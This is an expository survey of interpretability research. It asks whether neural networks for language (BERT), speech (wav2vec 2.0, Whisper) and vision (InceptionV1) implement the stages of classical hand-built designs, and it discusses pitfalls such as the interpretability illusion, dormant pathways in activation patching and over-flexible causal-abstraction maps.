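Neuron 221 in BERT's last layer seems to have a clear meaning in each of three sets of text, but the three meanings are unrelated. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) searched 164,246 questions from Quora for those that activated the neuron most. The top examples asked what songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears meant. In sentences from Wikipedia, the top examples described historical events and began with a date, such as "On 15 September 1940". In novels, they included characters taking a document out of a briefcase and a business card out of a pocket.

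Bolukbasi and colleagues tested how general this was by asking annotators to look for patterns in groups of ten sentences, without telling them how the sentences had been chosen. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the groups that most activated a neuron but in only 14% of random groups, so the annotators were not just imagining patterns. However, a typical neuron had two or three different patterns across the four datasets, and random directions in activation space produced patterns as often as neurons did.

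Bolukbasi and colleagues trace much of the illusion to how BERT arranges sentences. Sentences on similar topics have similar activations, and each dataset occupies its own region of activation space. The sentences furthest along any direction therefore tend to be close together and resemble one another, whatever that direction represents in BERT. They recommend testing every description of a direction on several datasets.

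New text helps most when it separates explanations that the old text could not. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, imagine a translation model that learned Spanish from sentences in which every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. One neuron makes the model choose the masculine "el". Sentences like these can't show whether the neuron detects doctors or men, but sentences about female doctors and male nurses would.

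Matthew Leavitt and Ari Morcos made a broader version of this complaint in 2020. As Lee and colleagues summarise it, too much interpretability research used heatmaps and visualisations to build intuition instead of stating hypotheses that evidence could refute. "Neuron 221 detects questions about songs" is a good hypothesis by this standard because its prediction about novels could be tested, and turned out to be false. A looser description, such as "neuron 221 responds to culture", would fit almost any result. Lee and colleagues think that studies based on interventions meet this standard more often, but that many still fall short because the same intervention has different effects on similar inputs.

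### Interventions that open an unused pathway

A probe can find information that a network never uses, such as a rhyme that does not affect a language model's choice of words. Activation patching tests whether the network uses the information, but it can also mislead, particularly when researchers patch a single direction in activation space instead of a whole component.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, found that patching a direction can change the output as if a feature had changed, even though the network doesn't normally use that direction. The patch does this by activating what they call a "dormant parallel pathway".

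A network of three units is enough to show how this works. Suppose the network should output −1 for a singular subject and 1 for a plural one:

- Unit p holds the right value, but later layers ignore it.
- Unit q is 0 for every normal input, though later layers would respond to it.
- Unit r holds the right value, and later layers use it.

The output is r + 2q. For a singular subject, (p, q, r) is (−1, 0, −1) and the output is −1. For a plural subject, (p, q, r) is (1, 0, 1) and the output is 1.

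Now a researcher patches the direction that mixes p and q equally, copying the sum p + q from the plural run into the singular one. This raises the sum from −1 to 1, and the patch splits the increase evenly between the two units, so p becomes 0 and q becomes 1. The output is now −1 + 2 × 1 = 1, as if the subject were plural. The researcher might wrongly conclude that the network stores number in this direction, even though p has no effect on the output and q never varies unless someone interferes. In this example, patching p and q separately would expose the mistake, because neither patch would change the output.

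Makelov and colleagues argue that the method needs further evidence that the patched direction is one the network really uses, though they don't reject the method itself. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, who use similar interventions to locate the variables of an algorithm, published a reply in 2024. According to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025), one argument in the reply was that the resulting explanations are still useful because they allow researchers to predict and control the model. This is a fair answer if the goal is control, but it doesn't help with a design hypothesis, which is about what the network does without intervention.

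### Swapping the value of one stage

Causal abstraction, a framework that Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed for neural networks, defines more strictly what it means for a network to implement an algorithm. It requires a mapping between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables such that changing a variable has the same effect as changing the corresponding activations.

Researchers usually test a design with an interchange intervention. Suppose a network adds three numbers, a, b and c, and the design first computes S = a + b and then adds c. The researcher guesses which activations hold S, then runs the network on a base input, (1, 2, 3), for which the answer is 6, and on a source input, (4, 5, 6), for which S is 9. The researcher copies the activations that supposedly hold S from the source run into the base run. If the design is right, the network should now compute 9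 + 3 and output 12, which is the correct answer to neither input.

Other results would suggest that the activations hold something else. The table gives the expected output in each case and adds a second source input, (4, 5, 9).

| What the copied activations hold | Output with source (4, 5, 6) | Output with source (4, 5, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| a + b, as the design says | 12 | 12 |
| b + c | 12 | 15 |
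| a + c | 12 | 15 |
| a alone | 9 | 9 |
| The complete sum | 15 | 18 |
| Nothing that the network uses | 6 | 6 |

An output of 12 in the first test would rule out the last three possibilities, but it would not show that the network adds a and b first. A network that adds b and c first would also output 12. The second source input distinguishes the two designs. Researchers therefore repeat the swap for many pairs of inputs and report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of cases in which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

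A real network may spread S over many units, so researchers usually have to search for it. In distributed alignment search, they train an invertible map, φ, that converts a layer's activations into a new set of numbers, some of which stand for S. They swap those numbers between the two runs, then use the inverse of φ to convert the result back into activations. Training adjusts φ until the network's output matches the algorithm's as often as possible.

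### How a flexible mapping can fit any algorithm

Because researchers train φ to succeed, it can perform the computation itself, as a probe can. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if φ can be any invertible map, any algorithm for a task will pass the test on any network that solves the task. In the addition example, both "a + b first" and "b + c first" could score 100% on the same network.

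The theorem needs five assumptions, which Sutter and colleagues consider mild. The main two are that no layer gives two different inputs identical activations, and that every layer has some activations that would lead to each possible output. The other three are that the possible inputs can be listed, as all texts can, that the network is large enough to fit the algorithm's steps in order, and that it solves the task. Under these conditions, the activations identify the input exactly, so the map can act like an enormous lookup table. It can identify the two inputs from their activations and return new activations that make the later layers give the answer the algorithm predicts.

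Sutter and colleagues had language models complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". They tested whether the models matched an algorithm that works out the order of the names and uses it to choose the answer. With a flexible non-linear map, Pythia models with random weights matched this algorithm perfectly, although they could not do the task at all.

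In another experiment, a small network had to decide whether two pairs of items were alike, meaning that both pairs contained equal items or both contained unequal items. With a linear map, the algorithm's intermediate results were easy to find in the first layers but much harder in the third. With a non-linear map, this difference disappeared. The map the researcher allows can therefore affect where a stage seems to be in a network, and so the order in which stages seem to occur.

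An obvious remedy is to allow only linear maps. In a 410-million-parameter Pythia model, a linear map's accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's own ability during training, as it should in a good test. Sutter and colleagues lean towards linear maps for this reason, but admit that they can't justify the choice formally. They also found that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself, which suggests that even these maps can learn part of the task.

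Restricting the map to a linear one also assumes that networks store the relevant information linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) finds no known case of a pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable non-linearly, though small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols do. Sutter and colleagues are less confident and cite several studies suggesting that language models encode some concepts non-linearly. A linear map is still a reasonable default, but failing to find a stage with one doesn't prove that the network lacks it.

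Testing on new inputs is another safeguard. When Sutter and colleagues trained the flexible map on some names and tested it on others, it failed, apparently because it had memorised facts about particular names. The new inputs have to differ in kind from the training examples, because the same maps often did well on new but similar ones. Researchers can also use the controls developed for probes, by fitting the same map to a random network or to a meaningless algorithm and comparing the scores.

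### Several explanations that pass the same tests

Méloux and colleagues asked whether a network has only one explanation that passes the field's usual tests. They chose networks small enough to check nearly every possibility. Their main example has two hidden layers of three units each and computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. XOR can be built from simpler steps in many ways. One is to check that at least one input is true and that they are not both true. Another is to check for "the first but not the second" and "the second but not the first", and accept either.

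Starting from the network, they found 85 smaller sub-networks that each computed XOR perfectly on their own and had, on average, about 536 consistent interpretations. Starting instead from just two candidate algorithms, they found 159 ways to map them onto the network with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including at least one for each algorithm. Some of these explanations differ only in where they place the same algorithm in the network, but others describe different computations.

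As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of interpretations found by starting from the network rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one interpretation.

XOR is an extreme case because two true-or-false inputs give only four combinations, so explanations have few chances to disagree. When Méloux and colleagues trained a network on several logical functions at once, the number of explanations fell, though it stopped falling significantly after four functions. A large language model has to do far more with its units, so far fewer explanations may fit it. Nobody has demonstrated this, and Méloux and colleagues argue that the burden of proof lies with those who think the problem disappears in larger models. They found 3,209 working sub-networks in the last few layers of a larger network that tells handwritten zeros from ones.

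They considered choosing the simplest explanation, but in their experiments simplicity didn't single one out. They see more promise in requiring an explanation to account for all of the network's states, including the parts it leaves out, and in combining several kinds of evidence. They also raise the possibility that there is no single right answer, as when two formulations of classical mechanics posit different entities but make the same predictions. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* argues instead that every network has one correct explanation, given by the steps it actually carries out.

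Someone testing an old design can make progress without settling that dispute. The question is usually whether the network follows the engineers' method or one of a few plausible alternatives, such as looking up memorised cases. A useful experiment includes inputs for which these methods would produce different outputs, as the two ways of adding three numbers did for (4, 5, 9).

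## Do speech networks rebuild the stages of the classical recogniser?

A speech recogniser turns a recording into text, and the classical version was a hand-built pipeline.

The first part cuts the recording into overlapping frames, usually 25 milliseconds long and starting every 10 milliseconds. A mel filterbank then measures the energy of each frame in, say, 40 frequency bands. The bands are narrow at low frequencies and wide at high ones, to imitate human pitch perception. A logarithm compresses the results, because people perceive loudness roughly logarithmically.

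Next, the acoustic model scores how well the frames fit each phone, a single speech sound such as the "r" in "rice". Speakers may stretch or shorten a phone, so engineers represented it as a hidden Markov model, a chain of states with a probability of staying in each state or moving on to the next. For each state, a mixture of bell curves gave the probability of any set of frame measurements. *Self-Supervised Speech Representation Learning* (Mohamed, Lee and colleagues, 2022) describes how engineers first modelled each phone by itself and later modelled it in the context of its neighbours, which affect how it sounds. The recogniser in *Fast and Accurate Recurrent Neural Network Acoustic Models for Speech Recognition* (2015) distinguished 9,287 phones in context.

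A pronunciation lexicon lists the phones in each word, and a language model gives the probability of each sequence of words. Finally, the decoder searches for the best sequence according to the rule

W* = argmax P(O|W) · P(W)

Here O is the sequence of frame measurements, W is a candidate sequence of words, and W* is the recogniser's output. P(O|W) is the probability of those measurements if the speaker said W, which comes from the acoustic model and the lexicon. P(W) is the prior probability that someone would say W, which comes from the language model. "Argmax" means choosing the W that makes the product largest. The rule follows from Bayes' theorem, P(W|O) = P(O|W) · P(W) / P(O), because P(O) is the same for every candidate.

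Suppose someone says "white lice", and the sound fits "lice" three times better than "rice". If the language model makes "white rice" fifty times more probable than "white lice", the combined score favours "rice" by a factor of 50/3, or about 17, and the recogniser wrongly outputs "rice". An engineer can trace this mistake to the language model because a classical recogniser scores sound and language separately. A neural recogniser may not separate them. If it follows the classical design, it should compute something like mel features, then phones, then words, and keep the evidence of the sound apart from expectations about language.

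### Filters learned from raw sound

A network can take in the raw waveform, thousands of air-pressure measurements per second, and learn its own filters. Sainath, Weiss and colleagues (2015), in *Learning the speech front-end with raw waveform CLDNNs*, trained such a network on over 2,000 hours of speech, and it performed as well as the same kind of network with mel features. This shows that a recogniser can work without a fixed filterbank. It is weaker evidence that networks rediscover one, because the filters started out as gammatone filters, an older design that also imitates the ear.

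LEAF, a learnable replacement for the mel filterbank (Zeghidour, Teboul and colleagues, 2021), raises the same difficulty. Each filter had the fixed shape of a wave that fades out at both ends, so training could change only its centre frequency and width. The researchers started the filters at mel spacing and trained the system to classify sounds of all kinds. The filters stayed close to where they began, although the lowest moved from about 100 Hz to about 60 Hz. The researchers took this as a sign that the mel scale is a strong starting point.

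LEAF's filters started from mel spacing, and their shape was fixed. In another version with the same starting point, training could change all 401 numbers that define each filter, and the filters ended up spiky and widely scattered across frequencies. The learned filters in LEAF also contributed little to its accuracy. Across eight tasks, LEAF averaged 76.9% and ordinary mel features 73.9%, but mel features reached 76.4% once a learned form of compression replaced the logarithm.

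In *Learnable Frontends that do not Learn*, Anderson, Kinnunen and Harte (2023) tested directly whether the starting point determines the result. They trained LEAF-style filters from four starting points: mel spacing, the similar Bark scale, even spacing and random filters. The two tasks were detecting when someone is speaking and identifying 397 species of bird. They measured the filters' movement on a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (no overlap with the original).

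| Starting filters | Movement, speech detection | Score, speech detection (F1) | Movement, birds | Accuracy, birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spaced | 0.07 | 0.862 | 0.43 | 73.4% |
| Mel | 0.13 | 0.858 | 0.22 | 71.8% |
| Bark | 0.10 | 0.860 | 0.30 | 71.6% |
| Random | 0.23 | 0.807 | 0.51 | 71.5% |

The evenly spaced filters moved least during training and scored slightly better than the mel filters, whereas they should have moved towards mel spacing if speech detection required it. The random filters scored clearly worse on speech, yet training did not move them to any of the better solutions. Anderson and colleagues therefore attribute the lack of movement to the training procedure rather than to any advantage of the mel scale. Neither of their tasks was transcription, which may need finer detail about frequency.

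Filters that start at mel spacing and barely move during training will look like mel filters whether or not the mel scale suits the task, so finding them is almost no evidence that it does. A fair test needs a network with no mel filters built in.

### Sounds, phones and words by layer

wav2vec 2.0 is such a network. It passes the raw waveform through convolutional layers and then through a transformer. In training it receives no transcripts. The procedure hides stretches of the recording, and the network has to pick out the true hidden segment from a set of distractors. Pasad, Chou and Livescu (2021), in *Layer-wise Analysis of a Self-supervised Speech Representation Model*, examined what its layers contain, using two measures that do not require training a classifier.

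The first is canonical correlation analysis. It finds a weighted sum of a layer's activations and a weighted sum of other measurements, such as mel features, that correlate as strongly as possible. It then finds further pairs of sums, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and averages the correlations to give a score of at most 1.

The second is mutual information. The researchers sorted the activations for individual phones into 500 clusters and calculated how much the cluster c reveals about the phone y:

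I = Σ p(c, y) · log [ p(c, y) / (p(c) · p(y)) ]

If clusters and phones were unrelated, p(c, y) would equal p(c) · p(y), so every logarithm would be zero, and so would the mutual information, I. If each cluster contained only one phone, the mutual information would reach its maximum, about 3.6 for the study's 39 phones. The researchers made the same calculation for 500 words.

In the large models, the later convolutional layers and the first transformer layers had correlations above 0.75 with mel features. This is better evidence than the LEAF filters provide, since nobody put mel features into the network. A follow-up, *Comparative Layer-wise Analysis of Self-supervised Speech Models* (Pasad, Shi and Livescu, 2022), added untrained networks as a control, and their correlations were only about as high as the lowest ones in trained models. The measure allows any weighted sums, though, so a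 high score means that the layers hold much of the same information as mel features, not that the network's filters have mel spacing.

The pattern was less clear in the later stages. The table lists the transformer layers where each kind of information was strongest in two versions of wav2vec 2.0.

| Information | 12 layers, trained on 960 hours | 24 layers, trained on 60,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
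| Phones | 6–7 | 11, and again at 18–19 |
| Word identity | Similar to phones | 12–18 |
| Word meaning | 7–8 | 14–16 |

Pasad and colleagues describe a hierarchy from acoustics to phones, then word identity, then meaning. The first part of the larger network fits this description, but phones become prominent again after the word layers, which would not happen in a classical recogniser. In the smaller network, phones and words follow nearly the same curve across the layers.

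The evidence for a separate word stage is also weaker than it looks. The researchers averaged the activations over the whole duration of a word, and an average of purely phonetic information would often be enough to tell "agree" from "table" without a lexicon. Their measure of meaning provides better evidence because it compares the activations with word vectors learned from text, in which words with related meanings lie close together. Similar sounds alone should not produce much of a match.

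After the middle layers, the activations become more like the network's early features again, apart from an irregularity in the last two layers. This reversal happens because the network is trained to identify a hidden piece of its input. Pasad and colleagues found that in versions trained further to produce transcripts, the final layers no longer showed the reversal and encoded word identity better.

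The training task also affects which layers hold the most information about phones and words. Pasad and colleagues compared 11 speech models and found that in models trained to recover their own early features, this information peaked in the middle layers and then dropped. It was concentrated in higher layers in HuBERT and similar models, which learn to predict which cluster a hidden frame belongs to, using clusters taken from an intermediate layer of an earlier model. In HuBERT's first round of training, when the clusters came from simple acoustic features, phonetic information peaked in a lower layer. The middle-layer peak found with one training task therefore does not hold for speech networks in general.

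Pasad and colleagues tested how well two measures predict which layers are most useful for tasks such as transcription. The rank correlation was 0.90 for a layer's word information, but only 0.66 for learned mixing weights. This comparison is also relevant to BERT, because learned mixing weights are one of the two measures behind its apparent order of stages.

Engineers have also tried to build the hierarchy into the network, but its parts may not learn what the design suggests. Multi-Resolution HuBERT has blocks whose positions each cover 40 or 80 milliseconds of sound instead of 20, in the hope that these slower blocks would represent larger units such as words. Clark, Cevoli and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Analysis of Speech Self-Supervised Learning at Multiple Resolutions*, found that they did not. A version with the same resolution throughout had just as much word information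 in its middle layers and almost the same word error rate, 5.82% against 5.85%. The important feature was an additional training target partway through the network. Without it, the error rate rose to 6.35% and the middle peak in word information disappeared.

### Expectations about language inside the acoustic part

The classical rule keeps P(O|W) and the language model, P(W), in separate components. In *Towards Using Context-Dependent Symbols in CTC Without State-Tying Decision Trees*, Chorowski, Lancucki and colleagues (2019) found that networks trained with connectionist temporal classification (CTC) behave strongly like language models, enough to interfere with a separate language model that engineers add later. This is surprising because CTC seems to have no place for P(W). The network gives each frame a probability for every token, and CTC multiplies these across frames to get the probability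 of a transcript. The output at one frame does not depend on the output at any other.

Bayes' theorem suggests a way to test this. A CTC network directly estimates P(W|O), the probability of the words given the audio, and P(W|O) / P(W) is proportional to P(O|W). Before adding a new language model to the network, an engineer should therefore first divide out the P(W) it learned in training. Yang, Phan and colleagues (2025) did this in *Label-Context-Dependent Internal Language Model Estimation for CTC*, using a network trained on audiobooks and tested on TED talks, where the learned P(W) should often be wrong.

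| What they added to the network | Word error rate on TED talks |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 18.7% |
| A new language model | 15.9% |
| The same, dividing out how common each token is | 14.7–14.9% |
| The same, dividing out which tokens tend to follow which, estimated from transcripts | 14.5% |
| The same, estimated from the network's own outputs | 13.8% |

The last row is the best evidence that the network has learned word context. The gain over the transcript-based estimate is modest, but it comes from the network's own behaviour. The part of the system that a classical engineer would call the acoustic model therefore contains something like P(W).

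Whisper, OpenAI's widely used recogniser, has an encoder that processes mel features of the sound and a decoder that writes the text token by token, using the encoder's output. The encoder looks like the classical acoustic model, and the decoder looks like the language model. In *Beyond Transcription*, Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues (2025) tested whether the encoder deals only with sound.

They synthesised 700 sentences in which an unexpected word replaced a similar-sounding one that fitted better, such as "white lice" for "white rice". Whisper wrote the expected word instead of the spoken one in 153 of them. The researchers then replaced the activations of individual components with activations recorded from white noise. Replacements in the encoder restored the spoken word in 130 of the 153 sentences, and replacements in the decoder did so in 126. If the encoder carried only sound,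 replacing its activations should have made the sound harder to recognise and pushed Whisper further towards the expected word. In Qwen2-Audio, which joins Whisper's encoder to a large language model, encoder replacements corrected 171 of 251 errors.

Glazer and colleagues conclude that the encoder itself contains expectations from context. The result supports this, but less strongly than the percentages suggest. When Whisper scores two words almost equally, almost any disturbance might change which one it chooses, and the totals appear to count a sentence as corrected if any of many patches worked. A stricter test would apply the same patches to sentences that Whisper had transcribed correctly. If the noise removed only expectations, those transcripts should stay the same.

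The researchers also tested whether the encoder represents meaning. They synthesised speech for 50 terms from each of 11 categories, such as fruits, tools and countries, and trained linear probes to tell pairs of categories apart. Average accuracy rose with depth to 85.6% in the last layer, compared with 50% for guessing. Countries were the easiest category, at 91.2% on average, and clothing was among the hardest, at 72.6%. Sound could explain part of this pattern, since many country names end in "-ia" or "-land" and many professions end in "-er". Training the same probes on an untrained encoder, or on the words' phones alone, would show how much of the accuracy requires meaning.

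Evidence from ordinary phrases is also uncertain. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) examined whether Whisper's activations for phrases such as "pick up" depend on how common and how predictable the phrase is. In the encoder, the 95% interval for the effect of predictability narrowly included zero. Together with the CTC results, these studies make it likely that acoustic encoders learn some word context. It is still unclear how much Whisper's encoder learns and whether that includes meaning.

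The encoder also retains details of the sound that aren't needed for a transcript. In *Heard but Not Heeded* (2026), a linear probe on Whisper's encoder classified speech by speaking style, and its accuracy rose from about 51% at the first layer to 83% at the last (chance is 14% for the seven styles). A classical acoustic model drops such details and passes on only scores for phones.

There is some evidence for the other half of the analogy, that the decoder acts as a language model. Glazer and colleagues skipped the later encoder layers and fed the decoder activations from earlier ones. In one recording the speaker says "Yes, I need repose", but when given activations from layer 26, the decoder produced "Yes, I need to go to the bathroom." It seems to have kept the beginning and filled in the rest with plausible English, much as a classical recogniser would if P(W) outweighed a poor acoustic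 score. However, the decoder had never received such activations in training, so it may work differently in normal use.

Whisper also invents fluent transcripts for recordings that contain no speech. Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, reduced the problem by changing sparse features in the encoder. For the large version of Whisper, the share of non-speech recordings counted as hallucinations fell from 87% to 27%. They counted a recording when Whisper's own two confidence checks classed it as speech, so the figure partly measures how the edits affect those checks. Even so, the encoder, and not only the decoder, evidently influences whether the system treats noise as language.

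### A transcript inside speech language models

Speech language models accept a recording and answer questions about it without first writing out the words. In the older design, called a cascade, a recogniser produces a transcript and a text model reads it. In *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, Billa (2026) asked whether the newer systems are in effect cascades. When the transcript contains everything a task requires, a speech model that relies on text internally should give the same answers as a cascade, including the same wrong ones.

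The comparison is fair only if both systems have the same language model, so Billa built each cascade from Whisper and the language model inside the speech model being tested. Billa measured agreement with Cohen's κ, which is 0 when two systems agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. For Ultravox and its cascade, κ was 0.93 on sorting news stories by topic and 0.78 on common-sense questions. κ on the common-sense questions was only 0.65 when the cascade used a different language model. When Ultravox and its cascade both got a news story wrong, they chose the same wrong topic 96% of the time.

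Shared errors are more informative than shared accuracy, because two unrelated methods can easily reach the same score. But on news stories, 81% of the shared errors occurred even though the transcription was correct. These errors show that the two systems share a language model, as Billa had arranged, but provide little evidence about how either system turns sound into input for that model.

Evidence from inside the models is more direct. Billa used the output step of two speech models to convert their activations into words at successive layers, and found that the literal transcript emerged. Erasing the directions in the activations that predict text showed that the models needed this information to do their tasks. This is the clearest case of speech networks containing a stage of an old design and using it.

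Attaching an audio encoder to a language model that had already learned to work with text made that outcome more likely but did not guarantee it. Qwen2-Audio is built this way, yet its agreement with its matched cascade ranged from 0.54 to 0.85 on tasks where the transcript should suffice, and was close to zero on detecting sarcasm, where tone of voice matters. Its accuracy on sarcasm was barely above chance, so although it behaved differently from the cascade, it gained little from hearing the speaker's voice.

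## Do image-recognition networks use the features of earlier vision systems?

Before deep learning, engineers building a vision system first had to decide what to measure in the pixels. Most started with edges. A common tool was the Gabor filter, a small patch of light and dark stripes that fades out towards its borders. For vertical stripes, its value at a point x across and y up from the centre is

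g(x, y) = exp(−(x² + y²) / 2σ²) · cos(2πx / λ)

where σ sets the size of the patch and λ the width of the stripes. The program lays the filter over part of a photograph, multiplies the overlapping values and adds them up. The total is large where the photograph has an edge or stripe of matching width and orientation.

The next step was to summarise the edges in a region. HOG (histogram of oriented gradients), which Navneet Dalal and Bill Triggs introduced in 2005 to find people in photographs, divides the picture into small cells and records how much edge in each cell runs in each direction. SIFT (scale-invariant feature transform) does much the same around distinctive points, and engineers also used it to match photographs of the same scene taken from different viewpoints. Both methods tolerate small shifts, because an edge can move within its cell without changing the cell's histogram.

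A bag of visual words ignores position almost entirely. Engineers collected local descriptors such as SIFT from many photographs and grouped similar ones into "words", so one word might stand for patches that look like part of a wheel rim. The program counted how often each word occurred in a new photograph and passed the counts to a classifier. Part-based models, by contrast, keep track of where things are. A part-based bicycle detector has a template for each part and an expected position for it, and it scores a photograph by

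score = Σ (match of part i) − Σ (penalty for part i being out of place)

Each design makes a prediction about networks trained to classify photographs.

| Older design | What a trained network should do if it follows the design |
|---|---|
| Gabor filters | Its first layer responds to edges of particular orientations and widths |
| SIFT and HOG | Its early layers summarise edge directions over a neighbourhood and ignore small shifts |
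| Bag of visual words | Its answer stays the same when pieces of the photograph change places |
| Part-based model | It combines parts into objects, and its answer changes when parts are far out of place |

### Edges in the first layer

The first prediction is correct. The first layer of AlexNet, the network that won the ImageNet image-recognition competition in 2012, contains many striped filters of different orientations and widths, along with some blobs of colour. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) reports that researchers widely agree that Gabor filters often form in the first layer of vision networks. Unlike the mel-like filters in some speech networks, these filters start as random numbers, so their initial values don't explain their final form.

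However, a system can learn such filters without learning to recognise anything. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field trained a model only to rebuild small patches of nature photographs from a set of learned patterns. Training minimised

Σ (patch − Σ aᵢφᵢ)² + β · Σ S(aᵢ)

Here φᵢ is a pattern and aᵢ is how much of it the model uses for a given patch. The function S penalises each pattern the model uses, and β sets the weight of that penalty, so the model does best when it rebuilds each patch from a few patterns. The patterns became small oriented stripes, much like Gabor filters. Photographs are full of edges, and a single edge-shaped pattern can replace many patterns of other shapes.

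Gabor-like filters are better evidence about photographs than about how a network recognises objects, since a bag of visual words, a part-based model and a network that followed no known design could all begin with them. Tolerance to small shifts, which we would expect if a network worked like SIFT or HOG, is also weak evidence. Engineers have built some of this tolerance into many vision networks through pooling layers, which combine the activations within a neighbourhood.

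### Curves, and a circuit written by hand

Researchers have studied one later step, curve detection, in unusual detail. InceptionV1, a Google network also known as GoogLeNet, has ten neurons in a layer called 3b that seem to detect curves. Each responds most to curves of one orientation and gradually less as the curve turns away from it. Cammarata and colleagues divided the idea that these neurons detect curves into separate claims: that curves make the neurons fire, that many kinds of curves do so, that the neurons have no other important function, and that together they cover all orientations.

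The researchers tested what causes the activation by adjusting the pixels of an image until a neuron was as active as possible. The result was always a curve, even when they pushed the procedure to produce varied images. They also looked at photographs, and many of the ones that most activated one neuron, number 379, were of clocks. To check whether it was detecting clocks, they traced which inputs from the previous layer had driven it and found that these corresponded to the curves in the photographs.

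Nick Cammarata then labelled over 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly each one had activated neuron 379. Strong activations nearly always came from curves. Weak activations are far more common and were harder to interpret. Images of clear or imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the neuron's total activity. The researchers attributed the rest to labelling errors and noise, and found faint curves in many of the images that Cammarata had not labelled as curves. This explanation is plausible, but it relies on the researchers' reading of their own visualisations.

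The researchers could test the neurons more cleanly with drawn curves, because they could choose the orientation, radius and colour. Some drawings raised a neuron's activation to 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs. Colour made little difference, and activation increased as they gradually rounded a sharp angle into a curve. The detectors are also fragile, since barely visible changes to a drawing could shift the activation by several standard deviations.

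In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) traced connections back to the pixels to find out how the network detects curves. As Rabiza (2024) describes in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, they visualised the weights into each neuron, grouped similar neurons into families across the first five convolutional layers, and drew a diagram of how the families connect. Gabor filters feed into rough line detectors, which feed into better line detectors and early curve detectors, and these feed into the curve detectors in layer 3b.

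They then set the weights of an empty network by hand to follow the diagram. When they showed drawn curves to both networks, the hand-written neurons responded approximately as the trained ones did, across a range of radii and orientations. A wrong account of the connections would probably have failed this test, so the result is better evidence about procedure than any of the studies of BERT or speech networks.

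The result has two limits. First, the comparison concerns drawn curves, and a replacement could match the trained neurons on those while missing much of what they do with photographs. *Image Model Interpretability*, a list of open research problems, includes how well people can hand-code curve detectors, whether the code can handle colour, and how much performance it can recover. Second, the circuit stops partway through the network. Nanda points out in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* that its output is a neuron rather than the network's answer, so it is not an end-to-end account.

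Cammarata and colleagues found the curve-detection circuit by reverse engineering the network, not by working from an old program. They call detecting curves in natural images an arguably unsolved problem in classical vision. The circuit matches older designs only in its general plan of combining short edges into longer contours.

Later work suggests that the idea of separate detectors for separate orientations is partly a product of the method. The ten neurons leave gaps between orientations. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) used sparse autoencoders to find additional curve detectors that fill such gaps. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) used a method that looks for groups of directions instead of single ones, and found one group that covered every orientation continuously. On this account, the network represents orientation as a continuous quantity, and both the neurons and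 the sparse features divide it into separate ranges.

Looking at the whole group also explained why some curve-detecting neurons respond equally to a curve and to the same curve turned by 180°. *Structuring Sparsity* traces this to a second component of the representation, which repeats every 180°, as cos 2θ does, rather than every 360°, as cos θ does. An engineer who searched only for a bank of oriented detectors would have found the bank but missed this component.

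Curve detectors also occur outside InceptionV1. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) identifies them among the sparse features of a vision transformer, which takes in patches of a picture instead of pieces of text. *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network* used an existing model of how neurons in V4, an area of the visual cortex, respond to curvature along an outline. The model described some units in a trained network well. But natural images activated those units more strongly than the simple shapes used to fit the model, so the units may respond to more than curvature.

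### From curves to parts

If networks follow the part-based design, curves should combine into parts and parts into objects. *Zoom In* (2020) describes circuits for two kinds of object in InceptionV1. One detects dog heads through separate pathways for left-facing and right-facing heads, which the network then joins. The other detects cars and is a clearer example of building from parts. Windows activate the car detector when they appear in the upper part of its receptive field, and wheels activate it in the lower part. This is close to a part-based model, with the expected positions of the parts encoded in the weights.

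Examples like these supported a popular account of vision networks, in which early layers detect edges, later ones detect parts such as wheels, and the last ones recognise objects from their parts. But because the examples come from individual neurons, they show only that the network does some part-based computation, not how much its answers depend on it. Cammarata and colleagues note that curve detectors may sometimes help to detect fur. If so, even these neurons would contribute to recognising surfaces as well as shapes.

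### A cat with an elephant's skin

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) called this account the shape hypothesis and tested it against the alternative that convolutional neural networks (CNNs) mainly recognise textures such as fur and skin. They used an algorithm called style transfer to make images with the shape of one object and the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin.

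They made 1,280 such images from objects and textures that all four tested networks classified correctly. People and networks then chose among 16 categories, such as cat, elephant, bottle and car. People saw each image for 300 milliseconds, and their instructions didn't mention shape or texture. The researchers calculated the share of answers that matched the shape, counting only those that matched either the shape or the texture. If someone chose the shape's category for 20 images, the texture's for 60 and something else for 20, their shape share would be 20/80, or 25%.

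| | Answers matching the shape | Answers matching the texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet (InceptionV1) | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

InceptionV1, the network with the curve detectors and the part-based car detector, classified the images by texture more than twice as often as by shape. A network can compute contours and still give more weight to other features, so the presence of these detectors does not show that InceptionV1 recognises objects mainly by their outlines.

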